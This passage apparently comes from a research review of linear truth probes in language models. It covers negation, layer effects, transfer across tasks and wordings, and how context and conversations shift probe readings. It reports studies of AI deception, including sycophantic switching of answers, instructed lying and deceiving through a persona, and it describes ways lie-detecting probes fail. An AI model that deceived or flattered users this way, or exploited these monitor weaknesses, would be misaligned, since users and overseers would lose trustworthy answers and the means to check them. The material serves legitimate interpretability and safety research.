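| Paris is not in Japan. | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

When trained on only the two affirmative statements, the probe's direction is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which is twice the sum of t_G and t_P. Both coordinates are higher for the true affirmative statement than for the false one, so the labels don't distinguish t_G from t_P, and the probe relies mostly on t_P because it is longer. The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly.

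With all four statements, the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0). The second coordinate cancels because each class now contains one statement with +2 and one with −2. The new direction is (2, 0), which points only along t_G, and all four scores have the right sign.

The second coordinate is positive for both sentences that combine Paris with France and negative for both that combine Paris with Japan. So in statements of this kind, the polarity-sensitive direction records whether the two names belong together, regardless of what the sentence says about them. Marks and Tegmark had earlier suggested such a feature, which they called "close association", to explain why some models separate statements and their negations along different directions. In their results, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it also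 reverses, from 0.85 for statements about cities to −0.63 for the negated statements, because "France" remains the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in".

The problem also occurs in statements without the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". A feature that represented only whether x is larger than y would produce this pattern. In the bigger LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate along a common direction.

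In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) reproduced the flip in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The sum of the directions for affirmative and negated statements, in which t_P cancels as in the example, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts. Vicidomini also took sentences of both polarities and, without using polarity labels, searched for the direction along which their true and false versions differ most. The result was close to t_P (cosine similarity 0.959) and far from t_G (0.157), so the flipping feature was the more prominent one in this model.

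### Why the result depends on the layer

The formula also gives a condition for reversal. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction 2(t_G + t_P). A negated statement's activation, after subtracting the average, is τ(t_G − t_P). Multiplying the two gives its score:

score = 2τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the result holds even if the directions aren't perpendicular. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If they are equally long, it can't tell true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. Real activations are noisier than those in the formula, and most probes use logistic regression, but the condition fits the later findings well.

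Poulis and colleagues trained city probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4, but their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along t_P and t_G. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of it and t_G for only about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. In the middle layers, t_P's share shrank and t_G's became the larger of the two.

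These shares depend on the squared lengths of the two directions, so the probe should get negated statements backwards at layer 7, fail to separate true ones from false ones around layer 12, and work in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of the closely related LLaMA3-8B, where a probe trained on affirmative statements did fail to separate true negated statements from false ones accurately. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions are later at right angles, and finally they are the same.

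Poulis and colleagues' description of the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity seems slightly off. A probe that detected only whether a sentence is negated would score 0.5 on a set of affirmative statements, because they all have the same polarity. The early probes scored almost perfectly on such sets, which an association feature would explain.

### How "not" takes effect inside the model

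A linear probe that uses only association and polarity can't classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly. Let m be +1 if the two names belong together and −1 if not, let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and suppose the probe computes c + αm + βp. The scores must be positive for the true statements "Paris is in France" (c + α + β) and "Paris is not in Japan" (c − α − β). These scores sum to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores must be negative for the false statements "Paris is in Japan" (c − α + β) and "Paris is not in France" (c + α − β). These also sum to 2c, so c would have to be negative too, which no choice of weights allows.

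A linear probe can succeed on new affirmative and negated statements only if the model has already combined the truth of the underlying claim with whether the statement negates it. Success on negated statements is therefore evidence about the model. Combining the two takes some computation, which may explain why the general direction appears later.

Studies that trace how language models process negation place it partway through the network. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used one-word completion prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attention first carries information from "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then passes a representation of the whole phrase to the position where the answer forms, so that "not gas" promotes words such as "solid". The same components also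 suppress the original concept, but more weakly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma 3-12B, the effect of negation reaches the final token of a question mostly in layers 22 to 25, after passing through other words in the prompt. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) places the most important components for negation in the small GPT-2 model in layers 4 to 6, also near the middle.

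However, the computation often fails to determine the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues tested six models, which chose the right completion for 92–97% of affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of negated ones. Adding "not" moved the model's preference towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases, but attention in later layers promoted the original answer again. When they restricted that attention in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%.

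Recent commercial models have the same weakness. Yoon and colleagues took questions a model had answered correctly, negated them (e.g. "What is not the capital of Spain?"), and counted how often the model repeated its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. These tasks require a model to produce an alternative, which is harder than judging a finished statement, so the figures don't show how often the models would misjudge "Madrid is not the capital of Spain." But they make it unsafe to assume that a model has taken a negation into account.

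### Was the fault in the model or the probe?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They argue that the inconsistency lies in the models, and that simple probes work on negated statements if the model represents truth consistently. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The number of topics on which the probes succeeded rose with the capability of the model:

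| Model | Topics with success, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

In the more capable models, the kind of probe they used made little difference, which supports their view that the model matters more than the probe's design. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and they tested only one layer of each model. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the choice of layer.

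*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides a better test because it compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches them to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true and probed the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. The table shows how well a probe trained on affirmative city statements separated true negated statements from false ones, with Laubrock's sensitivity measure d′ converted to AUROC.

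| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The statements and the probing method were the same in both columns, so the change in the model must have caused the change in the result. Bao and colleagues are right to that extent. But when Laubrock trained a probe on the negated statements themselves, it separated true from false perfectly even in the base models. The base models therefore contained the information, and the probe trained on affirmative statements had instead picked out whether the city and the country belong together.

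The training data matter too. Levinstein and Herrmann's second round is weaker evidence against probing than it looks, because it contained so few negations. For the test on negated facts, the probe trained on about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones, so only 3.3% of the statements gave it any reason to abandon an association feature. In the two-direction formula, a mass-mean probe trained with a fraction q of negated statements has a direction proportional to

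t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P

When 3.3% of the statements are negated (q = 0.033), the unwanted part shrinks by less than 7%. It disappears only when half of the statements are negated. This calculation is only a rough guide to Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their neural network could have learned a more complicated rule. They acknowledged that more negations would probably produce better probes.

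Bürger and colleagues trained probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Ordinary logistic regression then classified statements on unseen topics with 94.5% accuracy, about the same as the 93.9% of their own method, which estimates t_G explicitly. So this test didn't require a special probe. The results aren't directly comparable with Levinstein and Herrmann's because the model, layer and type of probe all differ, but balanced data seem to solve much of the problem.

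The failure isn't inherent in probing. It arises when, at the layer being probed, the model has a prominent feature that flips with polarity and the training data don't penalise the probe for using it. Any particular probe could still have this problem, which is a reason to be careful with probes. At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe showed no problems on held-out affirmative statements, and only testing it on negations would have revealed that it reversed on them.

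### What the test says about belief

A probe that reverses on negated statements doesn't read truth, but it might still read belief, depending on how the model processes the negation. If the model ignores the "not" and treats the false statement "Bokaro is not in India" as true, a probe that gives the statement a high score matches the model's belief.

Laubrock's two base models come close to this case. They answered poorly about negated statements, even though a suitably trained probe could read the truth perfectly, and fine-tuning repaired their answers. It isn't obvious what such a model believes, because its answers suggest that it misjudges negated statements, while the decodable information suggests that it has worked out whether they are true. But information that the model doesn't use in answering is weak evidence of belief. For these models, the reversal is clearer evidence against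 reading the probe as a truth detector than against reading it as a belief detector. If a model does judge negated statements correctly, the reversal rules out both readings.

Passing the test is much less informative about belief. Consider again a model that wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, and suppose that it handles negation properly:

| What the probe reads | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." | "Sydney is not the capital of Australia." |
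|---|---|---|
| The fact | Low | High |
| Common opinion | High | Low |
| The model's belief | High | Low |
| Association between the names | High | High |

If a probe tracks only how strongly the terms in a statement are associated, adding "not" doesn't change its score. The score reverses if the probe tracks facts, common opinions or the model's beliefs, so adding negated statements to the training data rules out association but doesn't distinguish among the other three.

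Marks and Tegmark found some evidence that the direction a probe learns from both affirmative and negated statements affects the model's answers. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far LLaMA-2-70B moved towards calling them true, where 1 means as confidently as it does for true statements. The effect was 0.58 with the mass-mean direction from affirmative city statements and 0.81 when negated statements were included. Training on opposites didn't always help, though. In LLaMA-2-13B, the effect of the direction from number comparisons fell from 0.71 to 0.26 when "smaller than" statements were added to the "larger than" ones.

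Even a consistently strong effect on these data wouldn't show whether the probes read truth or belief, because the models probably judge most of the statements correctly. The first and third rows of the table differ only because the model is wrong about Sydney.

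## What happens to truth probes on new topics, tasks and wordings?

A probe that handles negation may still depend on some other peculiarity of its training data. For example, a classifier can judge number comparisons such as "Ninety-two is larger than sixty-five" without using a language model.

Suppose the classifier only counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, and adds up a weight for each. "Ninety" has a weight of 90 and "sixty" a weight of 60, while the pairs "than ninety" and "than sixty" have weights of −180 and −120. If we ignore the units, the totals are:

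| Statement | Truth | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety-two is larger than sixty-five. | true | 90 + 60 − 120 | 30 |
| Sixty-five is larger than ninety-two. | false | 60 + 90 − 180 | −30 |
| Ninety-two is smaller than sixty-five. | false | 90 + 60 − 120 | 30 |
| Sixty-five is smaller than ninety-two. | true | 60 + 90 − 180 | −30 |

A positive total means the first number is larger. This matches the truth of every "larger than" statement and contradicts that of every "smaller than" statement. The word "larger" doesn't affect the result, because it appears in every training sentence and can't help separate the true ones from the false ones.

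Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers of this kind on words, word pairs and short strings of letters. Classifiers trained on "larger than" statements got 99% of held-out "larger than" statements right, and those trained on "smaller than" statements got 97% of those right. A classifier trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" got 0% right. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes, which use the model's activations, got 7% right on the same transfer with LLaMA-2-13B and 55% with LLaMA-2-70B. The smaller model's probe had therefore learned something very close to the word-counting rule, and more tests on "larger than" statements could not have revealed this.

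Number comparisons are an extreme case. When Garg trained and tested the words-only classifiers within other datasets from the same collection, they got 46% right on city locations, 53% on companies and 65% on Spanish vocabulary. Wording alone therefore can't explain a near-perfect probe on those topics. But a probe can also use narrow regularities that the model has learned, such as the association between a city and its country, which a words-only classifier has no access to.

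### Different tasks, different directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) looked for a common direction across seven question sets: three on general knowledge, two on arithmetic, one on reading comprehension and one on biology. Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and a second language model labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. For each question set, the researchers trained a logistic probe on Qwen's activation at the end of the answer.

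The probes transferred fairly well among the three general-knowledge sets. Accuracy dropped a lot for most other combinations, especially those involving biology or arithmetic. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, and pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59).

Azizian and colleagues use "nearly orthogonal" loosely, for directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means they are more than 60 degrees apart. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, and a similarity of 0.4 would be a considerable overlap. They also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and found that the remaining weights overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of tasks. This suggests that the tasks rely on different dimensions, but when several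 dimensions carry similar information, a sparse probe may use any of them.

Their best evidence comes from mixing tasks. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They then used the seventh task's labels to search for the weighted combination of the six tasks' directions that worked best on it. Even this combination did worse than the probe trained on the seventh task, so the six directions didn't contain everything that probe used.

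However, the labels in this experiment record whether the model's own answers were correct. A model that answers sincerely presumably believes its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so a perfect probe for belief would give them all high scores. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may instead rely on signs of difficulty or confidence, which could well differ between trivia and arithmetic. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a universal error detector, but weaker evidence against a common truth direction for statements the model didn't write.

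Poulis and colleagues used supplied statements that were all about the locations of cities but varied in difficulty. The harder statements require counting, for example "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes could read the truth of these statements only in late layers, as with sums, and probes trained on simple statements generalised much worse once the task needed a few counting steps. A version with only two cities behaved like the simple statements, probably because the model can check two facts without counting.

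Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the probes' directions, and could improve their transfer to other statements that only require recalling facts. So the direction a probe finds depends partly on what the model is computing when it reads the statement. If the model hasn't counted the German cities by the final full stop, it doesn't yet have a belief about the statement for even a perfect probe to detect.

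Training probes on more kinds of data helps them generalise. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which single-task probes failed to generalise, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets did better. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains from joint training, but describes transfer across datasets as challenging.

### When the wording is unfamiliar

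A probe can also fail because the model no longer represents whether a statement is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by changing how statements were written, then both training and testing their probes on the altered versions. A low score therefore can't be caused by a direction that suited only the original wording. It suggests that true and false statements are no longer easy to separate in the model's activations.

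They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish by machine, and rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, and 100 if it gives every token 1/100. The OLMo models' training text is public, and Haller and colleagues used it to confirm that perplexity was closely related to how often the statements' word sequences occur in that text.

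On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. AUROC also fell with rising perplexity on three harder question sets. The slope of the decline was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the least robust model, but only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. Keeping only the exam questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form raised the AUROC but didn't make the decline less steep.

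Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. But perplexity doesn't explain all of their results. Translation barely changed perplexity, yet it lowered the AUROC more than perplexity would predict. Negation did little harm once the probe had been retrained on negated statements, which fits the earlier finding that a suitable probe can often recover the information.

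They also tested a method without a probe, which shows the model six worked examples, asks whether a statement is true, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. Its AUROC fell faster than the probes' did, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for a small neural network. The model's stated judgements therefore got worse along with the probes' scores.

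If typos leave a model unsure which city a statement is about, a probe that accurately reads the model's beliefs will agree less often with the truth labels. The loss of separability is therefore a problem for anyone who wants a truth detector, but it isn't evidence that the probe was reading something other than belief.

Less drastic rewording may harm probes less. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changes of register (roughly, how formal or technical the language is) left the truth direction for medical questions largely intact, but negation and a change of corpus still caused failures. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are artificial and that reliable paraphrases in rarer but natural language would be a better test.

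### Evidence for a shared direction

Some probes transfer to very different topics. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on number comparisons, were 97% accurate on Spanish vocabulary, while Garg's words-only classifier, trained and tested on the same data, got 49%. When the probes were trained on affirmative and negated city statements and tested on negated vocabulary statements, they got 96% for LLaMA-2-13B and 99% for LLaMA-2-70B, while the words-only classifier got 50%.

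Garg expresses such results as the share of the available room that a probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the words-only score as the floor and an assumed ceiling of 1, the number-to-Spanish transfer gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. A better words-only classifier might score higher than 0.49, but it probably couldn't learn anything about Spanish vocabulary from the spelling of numbers, so the probes must have used something that the model contributed.

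Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer between more varied kinds of truth. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types:

| Type | Example of a statement labelled true |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
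| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the other four. But such probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two further datasets. One contained sycophantic answers, in which the model answered a science question and then switched after a self-described expert preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues count the switch as a lie, but the expert might have changed what the model believed, in which case the new answer would not be a lie.

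In the other dataset, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. A probe that still read truth perfectly would rank these examples backwards and score 0. The probe scored 0.55, which suggests that the instruction disturbed it in some other way.

Ying and colleagues argue that a common truth direction may exist even when probes fail to transfer. A probe uses whatever separates its training statements, which may be a mixture of a general truth signal and one specific to that dataset. On new data, the specific signal becomes noise and can outweigh the general one. In support, they report that a single probe trained on all their datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probes.

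A probe trained on several subjects at once can work on all of them even if each has an entirely separate truth signal, so that result is weaker evidence of a shared signal than it seems. If truth in biology lay along one direction and truth in arithmetic along another at right angles to it, adding the two directions could give a probe that works on both subjects. Azizian and colleagues added up the weights of the probes for their seven question sets, and the sum worked roughly as well as a probe trained on all seven sets at once. The transfer among the five truth types is better evidence of something shared, because a probe trained only on definitions could not have learned a separate direction for ethics.

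Some truth signals also seem to be specific to one domain. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the truth domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions they found all worked across the domains. After removing four of them, they trained new probes on single domains, which still worked well on their own domain but fell towards chance on the others.

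### A measure that predicts transfer

Ordinary cosine similarity predicted only part of the pattern, with an R² of 0.56. Ying and colleagues got an R² of 0.98 by taking into account how the activations vary. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, and test statements whose activations have covariance Σ, their measure is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

The change matters because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. Their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. In a two-dimensional example, the activations might have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The probe weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposed. With the covariance included, the cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. The two probes differ only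 along the second axis, where the activations vary little, so they give most statements similar scores.

The formula is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well, which helps explain the R² of 0.98. The measure requires a probe trained on the test domain, and a researcher who has the labels to train one could use them to test the other probe directly. The measure is mainly useful here for showing that low ordinary cosines, including those reported by Azizian and colleagues, can understate how much two probes agree. This doesn't affect the accuracy losses they measured, which don't depend on cosines.

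Transfer also depends on how the model was trained after its initial training. Probes trained on the ordinary truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Statements on which the model has no view

A new topic may contain things that the model has never encountered, which is the case that the third class of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad is meant to cover. They define the classes by how well a model's knowledge K supports a statement φ:

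- true, if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false, if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither, if both probabilities fall short of their thresholds ζ and ξ

With both thresholds at 0.8, for example, a statement that the model gives a 50% chance belongs to the third class. A two-way probe has no such class. It puts every statement on one scale from false to true, and its training data contain nothing that would teach it to put unknown statements in the middle. The score for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" depends on how the statement's activation happens to align with the probe's direction, and it may be far from 0.5. A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't classify the statement.

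Their three-way probe, sAwMIL, also differs from an ordinary one in using every token of a statement. They train it in three stages:

1. They treat the activations of a statement's tokens as a group. A linear classifier looks for the tokens that best distinguish groups with the desired label, say "true", from the rest.
2. They label the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only those in the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" qualifies, since nothing before it is true or false.
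3. They train an ordinary linear classifier on these token labels.

They repeat this for "true", "false" and "neither", then combine the three scores into probabilities. They then apply conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled statements to set cut-offs. It gives a set of labels, rather than a single one, that contains the right label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. A set with two labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set means the statement is unlike anything in the data.

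The two-way probes made confident mistakes on invented statements even though they could abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had given three of them the same conformal step and counted every unclear verdict as "neither". A simpler three-way classifier on the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the dataset it was trained on, so much of the gain there seems to come from having a third class. sAwMIL's token-by-token training helped on new datasets and on whole sentences, where the simpler classifier did worse.

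They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't exact opposites. The pair had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 means both lie on a single line and 2 means they are fully independent. So, at least in these models, evidence that a statement is false is more than an absence of evidence that it is true.

Every "neither" statement in the training data contains made-up names, so a probe for this third class could learn to recognise strange words instead of the model's lack of knowledge. Statements about obscure real towns with ordinary names would separate the two, but researchers would have to establish that the model knows nothing about those towns. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are stand-ins that need further validation.

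In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how far such statements can move a probe's boundary. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including invented statements and fictional ones ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). They then relabelled one of these groups as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer classified as true.

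Across 21 models, the median loss stayed below 2% for city locations, 4% for medical uses of drugs and 8% for word definitions. Invented statements often moved the boundary at least as much as fictional ones, but which kind moved it more varied by topic. The effects were much larger in a parallel test with prompts. When 100 invented statements about cities preceded the question, the models stopped calling about half of the true statements true, compared with 27% after fictional statements.

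Relabelling statements doesn't change the model, so each test statement produces the same activation before and after. The probe results therefore can't show a change in the models' beliefs, although Dies and colleagues describe both results that way. They show how much a probe's verdict on one statement depends on how the researcher labels others. The dependence is slight for true statements about cities, which is reassuring about the method. It is larger for word definitions, where the paper's examples of unstable statements include "A violin is a string", whose label is doubtful.

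### What good transfer rules out

A probe might track a property that merely correlates with truth. Success on new data counts against this only if the correlation is absent from that data. For example, if a probe trained on number comparisons also works on Spanish vocabulary, where the relative size of two numbers is irrelevant, that rules out a probe that reads only size. But common opinion, expert acceptance and the model's own belief correlate with truth in both datasets, so the probe could still be reading any of them.

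It may even leave properties that are broader than truth. Frodo is fictional, so the statement that he carried something somewhere is literally false, and a model that knows he is a character doesn't believe it. The labels on the ethical statements reflect whether people generally approve of the behaviour. If a probe trained on empirical facts also works on both kinds of statement, it could be reading something like "correct by the standard that applies here" or "what a sensible person would endorse". Dies and colleagues treated fictional truths as not true, and they could train probes on that boundary too. The activations therefore support more than one boundary between true and not true, and the labels determine which one a probe learns.

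A probe can also transfer perfectly across topics because it has learned a surface structure that the answers share. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on honest and lying answers about geography separated honest answers from lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0, and probes trained on the other topics transferred equally well. Each topic had only 12 facts, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned such a structure instead of anything specific to deception. Testing on a new topic can't rule this out if the structure stays the same across topics.

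Testing a probe on more topics doesn't help to separate truth from belief if the model judges the statements correctly. If the model makes mistakes on a new topic, a probe that reads belief loses accuracy there. In a transfer study, this would look like a slight loss of robustness, even though the probe had followed the model perfectly and the model knew less about the new topic. Researchers can't distinguish this from an ordinary failure to generalise by looking at overall accuracy. They would have to check whether the probe's errors fall on the same statements as the model's.

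## Whose view does a probe read when the context pushes a false one?

To compare a probe's errors with a model's, a researcher has to know what the model takes to be true, but the model's answers depend on the text before the question. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. With the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) "You are a helpful assistant", the model answers that the landing was real. With "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", it answers that the government filmed it in Hollywood. A user's false claim or an instruction to answer wrongly can have a similar effect.

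"The model's belief" could then mean either the belief of the persona it is playing or its default belief, which is what it consistently says as the ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying by the default belief, so the conspiracy theorist's answer counts as a lie even though it is in character. They do this for safety, since the user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it. Judging each persona by its own beliefs would also miss some deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a model that deceives by switching to an ignorant persona, although "no persona is ever lying".

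### Premises, relevant and irrelevant

A probe that reads belief should respond to some contexts, because new information ought to change what a model takes to be true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much a premise changes a probe's score for the statement after it. In one dataset, the premise describes a picture the model can't see ("Four children are playing in some water"), and the premise may imply the statement ("The children are wet"). In the other, the premises are facts relevant to a school science question, and the statement proposes an answer.

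They then replaced the premises with random characters or with unrelated sentences, neither of which should affect the statement's truth. They measured the resulting error as

error = |p(irrelevant premise) − p(no premise)| / |p(real premise) − p(no premise)|

where p is the probe's score for the statement. An error of 1 means that the irrelevant text moved the score as much as the real premise did. These are the results for logistic regression on the science questions with Llama 2 7B, using the most accurate layer:

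| Probe trained | Score of right answers, with premises | Score of wrong answers, with premises | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| With premises | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Random characters contain no information about the length of the day in New York, so this part of the movement is hard to describe as a change of belief. Training with premises removed only about half of the errors.

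Schouten and colleagues also tested whether a model accepts what it is told about a premise, by changing only the words after the premise from "is correct" to "is incorrect". If the model relied on its own judgement of the premise, this change should not affect how it represents the statement that follows. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the change had a larger effect after instruction tuning than before. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. If so, a user's false premise could change a probe's reading without the model having learned anything.

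The directions also have some causal role. Shifting a premise's activations along a probe's direction in Llama 2 13B changed the score of the statement that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points. The 2024 version of the paper uses the term "belief directions", while the title of the 2025 revision uses "truth directions".

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far context turns the directions that truth probes read in *How Context Shapes Truth*. For each statement, they took the difference between the activations for a true and a false completion, once with context and once without, and calculated the angle between the two differences. In four models, the angle was smallest in the middle layers but never reached zero. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than context that agreed with it. A probe fitted without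 context may therefore be least reliable when the context pushes a false view.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth probe through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They appended a yes-or-no question, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". With φ as the probe's raw score, they summarised its readings as

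margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher on balance.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. After this instruction and two examples of wrong answers, the margin was negative. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer was expected rather than which was factual, so they retrained it on data that included opposite-day versions of the questions, still labelled by the facts. They used this more robust probe in their remaining main experiments.

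It reversed anyway. They replayed one conversation about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model endorses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On general science questions the margin stayed positive, but on questions about each conversation's topic it became negative. The model's answers changed too:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
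|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two, because people dispute the right answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, not changing its beliefs. Gemma hadn't written the replies in these conversations, but a conversation about consciousness in which it did had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two language models about their own consciousness, the probe's reading shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A plainly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the reading. After the chakras conversation, one further exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved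 the reading partway back.

This is good evidence against a lasting change of belief, but weaker evidence against a belief that depends on context, which could switch just as quickly. A researcher could also easily miss a probe that is reversed only on the topic under discussion, because it would still work on the general questions they might use to check it.

### When the user replies

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the stance in a user's reply ("that's wrong") from any answer the reply gives. On 200 trivia questions, asking Qwen2.5-7B to answer again corrected none of its wrong answers, but supplying the right answer along with a challenge corrected 65. Simply stating a wrong answer turned 77 of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

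Tran fitted a probe on first-round answers labeled as correct or incorrect, then applied it unchanged to the second round. If the probe read truth, its score should rise only when an answer became correct. The score rose by 0.64 on answers that the user corrected, but it also rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps.

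Part of the 0.38 rise could come from testing the probe on its own training questions. A probe fits those almost perfectly, so its scores for their wrong answers start near 0 and have little room to fall. When Tran fitted the probe on other questions, the rise was still 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B. It was 0.20 on Llama-3-8B, and the result did not hold up on the other four models.

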